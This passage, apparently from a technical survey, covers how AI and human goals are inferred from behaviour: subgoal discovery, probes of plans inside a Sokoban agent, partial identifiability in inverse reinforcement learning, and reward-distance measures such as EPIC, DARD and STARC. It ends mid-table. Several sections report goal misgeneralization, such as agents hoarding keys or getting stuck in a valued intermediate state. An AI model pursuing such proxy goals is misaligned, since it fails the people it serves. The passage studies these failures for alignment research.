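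When nobody has supplied a hierarchy, researchers can look for subgoals in recorded behaviour. *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (2016) uses a version of IRL that splits demonstrations into groups and explains each group by a reward at a single point. If a courier walks from the loading bay to the lift and then to a flat, the method might find two subgoals, the lift and the flat. *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery* (2019) reports that its learner performed much better than the imperfect experts it learned from. The subgoals were useful for training, but that doesn't show that the experts had them in mind. A list of subgoals also shows their order but not their purpose. The courier may go to the lift to get upstairs, or because a friend works next to it.

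### Plans inside networks

Some researchers look for plans in an agent's internal activity. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Other probes predicted the agent's own movements. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

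The researchers then altered the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. Adding the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one, often made it switch:

| Solved the level by the long route | Probe patterns | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 90.1% to 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
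| Route of a box | 56.2% to 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that individual memory channels in a network of the same design store future moves. Erasing what 59 of these channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network builds its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

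These researchers found steps of a plan, and there is strong evidence that the steps guide behaviour. The same findings are much weaker evidence about final ends. In the successful interventions, the agent changed its route and still put the boxes on the targets, as we would expect if the route is a means. The targets are the best candidates for an end, since plans extend backwards from them, and Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that mark where they are. But a channel can represent a target's position without the target being one of the agent's ends. Putting every box on a target also finishes the level, so we can't tell from ordinary play whether the agent's end is to cover the targets or to finish the level.

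The results for language models are less clear. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on navigating a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. If the key were only a means of opening the door, the model should have ignored it once the door was gone. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

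Their probes predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time after it had reasoned about the problem, but predicted all of the next five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% for one move and 0.1% for five. In preliminary tests, editing the model's activity changed its moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once. Arghal and colleagues conclude that there is no established way to reliably attribute goals to such agents.

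### Wants that people leave unsaid

A person's goal tree may be missing branches because people don't ask for things they expect to happen anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks an AI agent for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to pass through the city centre, which they would like to see. Some roads are closed, so the agent sends them by metro, and they miss the city centre.

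Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path to the goal goes through it. In their setting, whatever the person wants but leaves unsaid is a bottleneck in the person's picture of the world, though it may not be one in the robot's. Their algorithm finds out which bottlenecks the person cares about:

1. List the pictures of the world that the person might have, and find the bottlenecks in each. To test a state, the algorithm attaches a penalty to it that is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, there is a way around the state, so it isn't a bottleneck.
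2. Work out which combinations of bottlenecks the robot can visit on its way to the goal.
3. Ask the person about any bottlenecks that don't appear in any of these combinations.
4. Ask about the others in the order that minimises the expected number of questions. Stop when one plan covers everything the person might still want, or when no plan can cover what they have already confirmed.

The researchers prove that asking about the unreachable bottlenecks first never increases the expected number of questions. In simulated mazes with 64 squares, the algorithm needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. In a layout with four rooms, both methods needed 3.2. The simulated users always answered correctly, which real people may not do.

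In a study of 54 people, 68.5% said they would rather buy a robot that asked one well-chosen question than one that asked about everything, which meant 22 questions for a museum tour. This shows that people prefer to avoid needless questions, but it doesn't show that the algorithm finds what they want.

Although Tulli and colleagues call the city centre a subgoal, the tourist wants to see it for its own sake. Someone who cared about it only as a way to the museum would be happy to take the metro. The robot's question distinguishes an end from a means by raising a case in which the tourist can reach the museum without passing through the centre.

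### When a means becomes an end

Marklund and colleagues show how much can go wrong when a reward function mixes ends with means. They distinguish the reward r of a state, which is what it is worth in itself, from its value V, which also counts what it leads to. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

Here c is any positive constant and k is any constant, since neither affects which policy is best. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1, and is unrelated to the rationality parameter.

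The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε and reaches an instrumental state, which has a reward of -1. It can stay there or move on to a terminal state, which has a reward of M and leads back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Setting the value of the common state at 0 and β at 0.05 gives these numbers:

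| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| Terminal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

The instrumental state has a high value because it is one step away from 100 points. The proxy adds 5% of that value to 95% of the true reward, which turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 3.90. An agent that follows the proxy earns 3.90 points per step by staying in the instrumental state, but only about 1.02 by going round the cycle. It therefore stays there, and the person loses 1 point per step, which is the worst possible result. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 has this effect.

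Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation above zero, however small, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Whether slight conflation is dangerous therefore depends on the environment. If every attempt to leave the common state succeeded, for example, an agent with M at 100 would keep going round the cycle even with β at 1. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where the agent can seldom return to the states people want most but can easily remain in states that are valuable only for what they lead to.

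Marklund and colleagues give an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a reward function learned from data climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The game is much richer than the three-state example, although they caution that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Reading a tree from choices

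Learning from human choices can easily cause conflation because people choose things for what they lead to. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between moving to state A or state B from the same starting point. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the choice depends on V(A) − V(B). Common methods of learning rewards assume instead that it depends on the difference between the rewards of A and B, so they treat any difference in value as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this kind, such a method learns the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. The learned function predicts the person's choices perfectly, but in the three-state example with ε at 0.01, it traps the agent whenever M is above about 1.01.

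This makes it risky to build a tree by putting a person's most preferred outcomes at the top, because some of them may be means that the person values highly for how much they expect them to lead to.

Van Roy describes an alternative that scores a stretch of behaviour by the rewards along the way plus the value of the state where it ends, and learns both from people's choices. Researchers can separate the two by offering a choice between stretches that end in the same state. The value of that state then cancels out, so any preference comes from what happened on the way. For Alice, who chose vegetables over ice cream, a researcher could offer an ice cream that is just as healthy as the vegetables. If she believes this and still picks the vegetables, she probably likes them.

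The same problem arises for agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that, in one environment, was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The researchers trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and they describe what it learned as collecting keys and sometimes visiting chests. This strategy failed when keys were plentiful.

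*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same environment to compare an agent that values only chests with one that also values keys. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, both agents collect the keys and open chests, so they behave almost identically. With ten keys and three chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect more than it can use. Behaviour in the first maze would fit either goal tree, and the difference shows only when there are more keys than chests to open.

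### Matching two trees

None of the studies above extracts a goal tree from both a person and an agent and compares the two. To do so, a researcher would have to decide which nodes correspond and then measure the remaining differences.

One possible measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and label changes that turn one tree into the other. Suppose the parcel robot's final ends are delivery, intact parcels and saving power, while its principal puts saving power under delivery, as a means to it. Deleting that node and inserting it under delivery takes two edits. Changing "intact parcels" to "intact packaging" takes only one, although a robot with that goal might not care what happens to the contents. A useful measure would have to give some edits more weight than others, and differences in final ends should usually get the most. Two trees with the same ends and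 different means may not conflict, because different means can lead to the same end (equifinality).

To compare their programs, Davidson and colleagues used edit distance to find the human game most similar to each invented one. They also ran the programs on recordings of people playing and checked whether the programs rewarded the same behaviour. Running the programs can reveal that two goals are equivalent even if they are written differently. But the recordings have to include situations where different goals would reward different behaviour. For example, a program that rewards chests and one that rewards both keys and chests would rank recordings from a maze with three keys almost identically.

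All of this assumes that each side has a single tree, which may be false of a system with parts. Suppose the parcel robot has a gripping module that plays a jingle before every lift. The jingle is a means, possibly a mistaken one, if the module has learned that the vibration loosens parcels, but it is an end that the rest of the robot doesn't share if the module receives its own reward for playing it. Inspecting the module could settle which is true, but not whether the robot as a whole has the jingle as an end or only the module does. The same difficulty arises when the principal is a company, since its departments may pursue ends that its owners would reject. Giving each part its own tree and recording which parts can overrule the others would be more accurate than combining them all into one tree.

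## The view that behaviour does not determine goals

Sceptics doubt that anyone can work out an agent's goals by watching it, whether those goals are expressed as a list of weights or a tree. They have two main arguments. The first is that different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, so even unlimited data may not single one out, a problem called partial identifiability. The second is that every inference from behaviour to goals relies on a behavioural model, and a small error in that model can cause a large error in the inferred goal.

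### Two reward functions with one ranking

Consider a corridor with three positions, A, B and G. At A and B an agent can move forward or stay where it is, and reaching G ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. One agent, which we can call the plain agent, gets 1 point for entering G and nothing for anything else. The other, the shaped agent, has a very different reward function:

| Step | Plain agent | Shaped agent |
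|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | +4.5 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.5 |
| B to G | +1 | −4 |

Each policy that starts from A earns the same total under both reward functions, even though the shaped agent seems to value B and dislike G. Going straight from A through B to G earns the shaped agent 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 and the plain agent 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If they wait at B for one step first, each earns 0.81. If they wait at B forever, the plain agent earns nothing, and the shaped agent's half-point losses add up to 4.5 after discounting, which cancels the 4.5 it gained by entering B.

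The shaped agent's rewards come from the plain agent's by potential shaping. This gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and changes every reward as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In the corridor, the potential Φ is 5 at B and 0 at A and G. An agent gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when it enters B. It loses 5 when it leaves one step later, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the gain and loss cancel. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) requires the potential to be 0 wherever an episode ends, because the agent never leaves such a state and a gain from entering it would never be cancelled.

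Two other changes to rewards are just as hard to see in behaviour. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state, changes the reward for each possible result of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same. Suppose a lift takes the parcel robot to the right floor 90% of the time and to the wrong floor 10% of the time. A robot that gains 1 point for the right floor and loses 9 for the wrong one averages 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 points per ride. So does a robot that loses 1 point for the right floor and gains 9 for the wrong one, and so does a robot that gets 0 points for either floor. If they are otherwise alike, all three will use the lift equally often.

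Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment alike exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. Anyone who compared the corridor agents' rewards line by line would therefore report a deep disagreement where there is none. (Some measures of the distance between reward functions avoid this by removing the three changes first.)

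### What each kind of behaviour leaves open

Behaviour reveals the least about an agent's goals when the agent always acts optimally. If an agent always moves forward in the corridor, the plain agent's reward function would explain this, but so would one that also subtracted 100 points for every step spent waiting at A. These two reward functions have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. The plain agent would rather wait once at A and then go to G than wait at B forever, while an agent with the added penalty would prefer to wait at B forever.

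A noisy agent reveals more about its goals, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse that action is for it. Skalse and Abate consider two kinds of noise. A Boltzmann-rational agent applies the Boltzmann rule to the Q-values of the best policy. A maximum-entropy agent gets a bonus at every step for keeping its choices random, so it also considers how random its later choices can be.

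| Behaviour | Changes to the reward that an observer cannot detect | What the observer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any that keep the same actions best | The best policies |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum-entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

The last two rows are for an observer who knows how noisy the agent is. An observer who doesn't know this can't determine the scale of the reward either. In the corridor, moving forward from B is worth 0.1 points more than waiting one step for both agents, so with β = 1 each would move forward 52.5% of the time.

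Cao and colleagues use a count to explain why some freedom remains. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1, so behaviour gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns. In the corridor, A and B have four rewards in total, and behaviour gives two numbers. The two remaining unknowns are the potentials of A and B.

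Someone who wants to predict or copy a noisy agent in the environment where they observed it can ignore this ambiguity, because every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour also ranks the policies correctly there. The ambiguity becomes a problem when conditions change.

### When the hidden difference comes out

Suppose both corridor agents now discount at 0.8. The plain agent still goes to G. The shaped agent would lose 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5 points by waiting at B forever and 4 points by entering G, so it stays at B, as it would at any discount factor below 0.875. A larger potential makes the agent even more sensitive to the discount factor. With a potential of 100 at B, the agent loses 10 points for each wait and 99 for entering G. At 0.9, waiting forever would lose it 100 points, so it goes to G. At 0.89, waiting forever would lose it only about 91, so it stays.

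Making the lift less reliable has the same effect. When it goes to the wrong floor 20% of the time, the robot that dislikes wrong floors loses an average of 1 point per ride, and the robot that likes them gains 1. The first will start to avoid the lift and the second will seek it out, although their earlier behaviour was indistinguishable.

These examples illustrate a general result. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the discount factor or the effects of actions, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are nearly opposite to each other in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the effects of actions have changed, a reward function that fits the old behaviour can assign those actions any average reward. Their result assumes that a reward can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

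This undermines one of the main reasons for using IRL, which is that an inferred reward function should carry over to new situations.

### Watching in more than one environment

One response to this view is to watch the agent in several environments. A discount factor of 0.8 was enough to tell the plain agent from the shaped one, and the theorem by Cao and colleagues shows that using several environments can work in general.

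Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the theorem into a test that a researcher can run before collecting any behaviour. When only the discount factor differs, the test depends on whether the actions lead to sufficiently different places. For each state, the researcher subtracts the next-state probabilities of one action from those of another. In the corridor, moving forward minus staying gives these rows:

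- From A: (−1, 1, 0)
- From B: (0, −1, 1)
- From G: (0, 0, 0)

The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the number of independent rows is one less than the number of states. Here there are two independent rows and three states, so two discount factors are enough.

The theorem requires two agents with exactly the same reward function and a known kind of noise, which is a hard condition to meet with people. Watching one courier in several buildings is easier than finding two who want exactly the same things and differ only in patience. Developers can run copies of one AI agent in as many environments as they like, so this reply works better for the agent than for its principal.

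Some rewards can't be identified from behaviour, however many environments a researcher uses. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent and everything else in the environment. Customer demand is one of their examples. An agent that manages a shop's stock might value high demand for its own sake, but if it can't affect demand, that preference will never influence what it does. The preference would matter only if someone later put the agent in charge of advertising.

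Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features makes it easier to identify, and using fewer features makes it easier still. If the researcher assumes that the parcel robot's reward depends only on delivery, breakage and battery use, that assumption rules out a hidden preference for wrong floors. If the robot did have such a preference, the inferred weights would be wrong.

Researchers can also choose the environments in which they observe behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls ambiguity experimental if new environments could remove it, and representational if it comes only from how the reward is written, as with scaling. An observer who can design any environment needs a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε) to identify a reward over d states to within an error of ε. Going from 100 states to 10,000 at the same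 accuracy therefore at most doubles the number. For observers with less freedom, the paper offers an algorithm that repeatedly chooses the environment expected to rule out the most remaining reward functions. In the example of the three robots, a good choice would be an environment with a less reliable lift.

### Asking about single steps

Another reply is to combine behaviour with other data, such as choices between pieces of behaviour. Choices between single steps would separate the corridor agents, but choices between whole trips from A would not, because each trip earns the same under both reward functions. The plain agent prefers the step from B to G (1 point) to the step from A to B (0 points). The shaped agent prefers the step from A to B (4.5 points) to the step from B to G (−4 points).

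Skalse and colleagues prove that if such choices follow the Boltzmann rule with a known β, unlimited data will determine the reward of every step that can occur. Choices without noise reveal less, because they show only which piece is better, not by how much. The proof also assumes that people judge each piece only by the rewards within it. If someone prefers the step into B because of where it leads, that step would wrongly appear valuable in itself.

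Combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, provided each reveals a difference that the other misses. But most sources from the same environment miss similar things. A researcher who already has demonstrations from one building may therefore learn more from a second building than from a new kind of question about the first.

### A courier with three possible goals

All these replies depend on the observer knowing how the agent turns its goals into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward function.

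Without further assumptions, any reward function will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy anyway. Suppose a human courier always takes the long route, which breaks fewer parcels. Here are three explanations:

- The courier wants the parcels intact and plans rationally.
- The courier wants the parcels broken and is anti-rational, always choosing whatever serves this goal worst.
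- The courier has no goal and takes the long route regardless.

A researcher can't tell the rational courier from the anti-rational one by collecting more observations. The anti-rational explanation reverses both the reward function and the planner, and these reversals cancel out, so the two couriers behave identically in every building the researcher could design.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they show that this doesn't help:

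1. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only a short addition to produce the policy, by applying one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program that produces the policy needs only a short addition to produce an absurd explanation. It can pair a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs this policy. Or it can give 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Both are about as simple as an explanation can be.
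3. Reversing the signs also takes only a short addition, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes any chosen explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe each bias and its strength. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity would lead an observer to conclude that people have no goals, or that they want exactly what they do and never make mistakes.

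A mild assumption, such as that people choose better options more often than worse ones, rules out the explanation that the courier is trying to break parcels, which nobody seriously believes. The argument is stronger when two sensible explanations remain. A courier who leaves a parcel out in the rain may not care whether it gets wet, or may have forgotten to check the forecast. A robot that always brings parcels inside would have different goals from the courier if the courier does not care, but might differ only in memory if the courier forgot.

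The theorem also covers only behaviour. With an AI agent, researchers can look for evidence inside the network, such as the plans that the Sokoban-playing network extended backwards from its targets. An agent that had no goal and just repeated fixed moves would not need such plans. Researchers have no comparable way to read a courier's plans, so here too the agent is easier to study than its principal.

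### Which mistakes in the model matter

In practice, researchers pick a behavioural model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes each standard model can tolerate, leaving aside trivial environments:

| Model the researcher assumes | Mistakes tolerated when recovering the best policies | Mistakes tolerated when recovering the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | Cannot recover it even if the model is right |
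| Boltzmann-rational | Any pattern of noise in which every action is possible and the best is the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the randomness bonus |

The Boltzmann model does fairly well here. A courier might take the best of three routes 60% of the time and divide the rest between the other two in a way unrelated to their value. A researcher who wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise would still identify the best route, though not the order of the other two. Using the wrong β would not change the ranking at all, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

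With any of the three models, even a small mistake about the discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. For example, the shaped agent with a potential of 100 at B goes to G because its real discount factor is 0.9. A researcher who assumes 0.89 will infer a reward function under which going to G is best at 0.89. Under the agent's real reward function, staying at B would be better at 0.89, so the inferred reward function is wrong. Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0, for reward functions that rank policies identically, to 1, for opposite ones. They prove that with a wrong discount factor, no method based on these models can guarantee an error below 0.5. The same applies to mistakes about where actions lead. Researchers in reinforcement learning often choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily, and a person's discount factor can't be looked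 up.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Suppose a courier with β = 1 takes the long route 50.1% of the time, which implies a preference for it of 0.004 points. If the observed figure were 49.9%, the inferred preference would be the same size but for the other route. Even 10,000 trips would leave a typical sampling error of half a percentage point, too large to tell the two apart. The problem is less serious than this suggests, because Skalse and Abate's proof relies on reward functions close to zero, which belong to agents that hardly care either way. They suggest it would be natural to exclude such reward functions.

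These are all worst-case results, so they show only that some reward functions will mislead the researcher. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors about the reward, but more accurate models reduced them. That gives researchers good reason to improve their models of human behaviour, even though no model will be exact. Until those models improve, Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, checking the inferred rewards carefully and combining them with other data.

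### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because no amount of observation could establish them. They argue that some of them must be built into IRL, ideally as few as possible.

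It is less clear whose assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The courier's own view of which deliveries went wrong would be a sensible starting point, but people's judgments of their own values can depend on details as trivial as the order of the questions.

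Another option is to learn the behavioural model from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning people's biases and their rewards in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Researchers should state their assumptions next to the inferred goal and check whether other reasonable assumptions would change the result. If the courier's apparent indifference to wet parcels disappears once the model allows for forgetting, it is not good evidence of a difference in goals.

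### One model for two kinds of agent

Using the same behavioural model for a person and an AI agent is fair when both make decisions in the same way, but often they don't. The standard models discount exponentially, giving a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t. However, there is extensive evidence that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, which gives the same reward a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience.

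*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of how this affects a person's plans. Buying a gym membership is worth −1 point, exercising is worth −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30, and going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. Once the person is at the gym, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

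People with the same reward function can behave differently depending on how they deal with the conflict. A naïve person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises.

An AI agent with the same reward function that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would value the plan at −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so it would buy the membership and exercise. Suppose a researcher applies the exponential model to both the agent and the naïve person. The model fits the agent's behaviour. But the person buys a membership and goes straight home, which an exponential discounter would do only if the purchase itself cost nothing or was enjoyable. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for memberships and cares less than the agent does about the benefits of exercise.

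The same mistake can make different goals look the same. An agent that enjoyed buying memberships and had no interest in exercise would behave like the naïve person, and fitting the exponential model would give the same goal for both. Comparing an AI agent with a human therefore requires a behavioural model that fits each of them, even if the features and situations are the same for both.

Separate models remove the false difference, but they do not show what the agent should do for the person. Skalse and Abate prove that this remains ambiguous in nearly all environments with episodes of limited length if the person and the agent discount the next step differently. For any reward function the person might have, another explains their behaviour equally well but leads to different behaviour under the agent's discounting. Even if the researcher knew the naïve person's reward function exactly,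 someone would still have to decide whether an assistant should encourage them to exercise, as they planned, or let them go home, as they now prefer.

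## How far apart are two reward functions?

If researchers could express the distance between the reward functions extracted from an agent and its principal as a single number, they could rank candidate agents or set a maximum distance for deployment. The usual alternative is to train a new agent on the first agent's reward function and score its behaviour by the principal's. This is slow, and if the new agent does badly, the training may be at fault rather than the reward function. A good score can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who ranks three states A, B, C and an agent that has learned to rank them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

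### Why subtracting the rewards fails

The obvious measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two rewards at every step. This distance is 6.7 for the plain and shaped corridor agents, although their reward functions rank all policies identically.

Scale also distorts the distance between reward functions. Multiplying the plain agent's reward by 100 moves it 99 points from the original without changing any of the agent's choices. If the reward for entering G is shrunk to 0.01, the reward function is only 0.02 away from its own negative, which ranks every pair of policies in the opposite order.

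*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders the measures from weak to strong. The weakest is regret, the loss from acting on the wrong reward, which is 2 for the parcel robot's principal. Euclidean distance is among the strongest, because it requires the reward values themselves to match. Regret would miss the error of the agent that ranks B and C the wrong way round, because that agent's first choice is correct. A useful distance should count every difference that can change the ranking of policies and ignore the rest.

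### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It starts by putting each reward into a standard form that removes potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of the step to correct, and the capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping has given s a high potential, the reward for every step out of s is too low by the same amount. The formula subtracts the average reward for steps out of s, which is also too low by that amount, so the two errors cancel. The first term in the brackets cancels the error from the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

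EPIC then takes a sample of steps and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards, which ignores their scale:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) used it to compare learned robot rewards with hand-engineered targets. One older method scored 0.70 or 0.71 on all five tasks, so its rewards were almost uncorrelated with the targets. The paper's own method scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on four of them, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6.

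Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance D limits regret. If an agent that is optimal for reward R₂ replaces one that is optimal for R₁, the loss measured by R₁ is at most

16 × K × (size of R₁) × D / (1 − γ)

K is large if the optimal policies often take steps that are rare in the sample. The bound holds even if the effects of actions change, because EPIC makes no assumption about them, but it is loose. Suppose that K and the size of R₁ are both 1, γ is 0.9 and an agent earns between 0 and 1 point per step. The bound is then 160 times the distance. No agent can earn more than 10 points in total after discounting, so the bound is only informative if the distance is below about 0.06.

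In experiments, EPIC was more informative than the bound suggests. The researchers used a maze in which the agent steers around a wall to a goal. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, trained agents on each, and scored the agents by the true reward in both the original maze and one with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, random and expert steps | Score, same maze | Score, wall moved |
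|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separated the good rewards from the bad among the four learned ones. The last reward, Mirage, was designed to break the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random exploration seldom reaches that spot, so the distance placed Mirage closer to the true reward than any of the learned ones, yet the agent trained on it did about as badly as the worst of them. A sample that mixed random and expert steps exposed the problem,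 but someone comparing an agent with its principal would not know in advance where to look for such a spot.

### Rewards for impossible steps

To correct the reward for a single step, EPIC averages over moves between randomly chosen states, and many of these moves can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has no training data on such moves, so the values it assigns them are arbitrary.

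Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws the next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The last term can still include impossible steps, because S″ might not be reachable from S′, but these steps are much closer to possible ones than EPIC's are. The rest of the calculation is the same.

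In a game of dodging bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between one learned reward and the true reward was 0.69, which would make them nearly unrelated. But an agent trained on the learned reward scored 12.0, the same as one trained on a shaped version of the true reward. The DARD distance was 0.03. In a second test, a robot arm had to reach a target. Training on a reward fitted to labels gave a score of 82.3, while training on one learned from preferences gave 32.8. Yet the preference reward was closer to the true reward under EPIC (0.165 against 0.182). It was correctly farther away under DARD (0.064 against 0.050), but that gap is too small to indicate that training on it would give less than half the score.

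DARD also relies on the environment staying as it was modelled. Wulfe and colleagues found DARD poorly suited to environments where neighbouring steps earn nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. These remove S′-redistribution as well as potential shaping, then divide each reward by its size and measure how far apart the results are. One way to do the first step is value-adjusted levelling:

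c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the total reward expected from state s under some fixed policy, and S′ is the state that follows. The corrected reward is therefore the action's Q-value minus the value of the state. This is how much the agent gains or loses by taking that action once instead of following the policy. Any policy works, as long as it is the same for both rewards.

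Under the policy of always moving forward in the corridor, the plain agent's values are 0.9 at A and 1 at B, and the shaped agent's are 0.9 at A and −4 at B.

| Step | Plain agent | Shaped agent |
|---|---|---|
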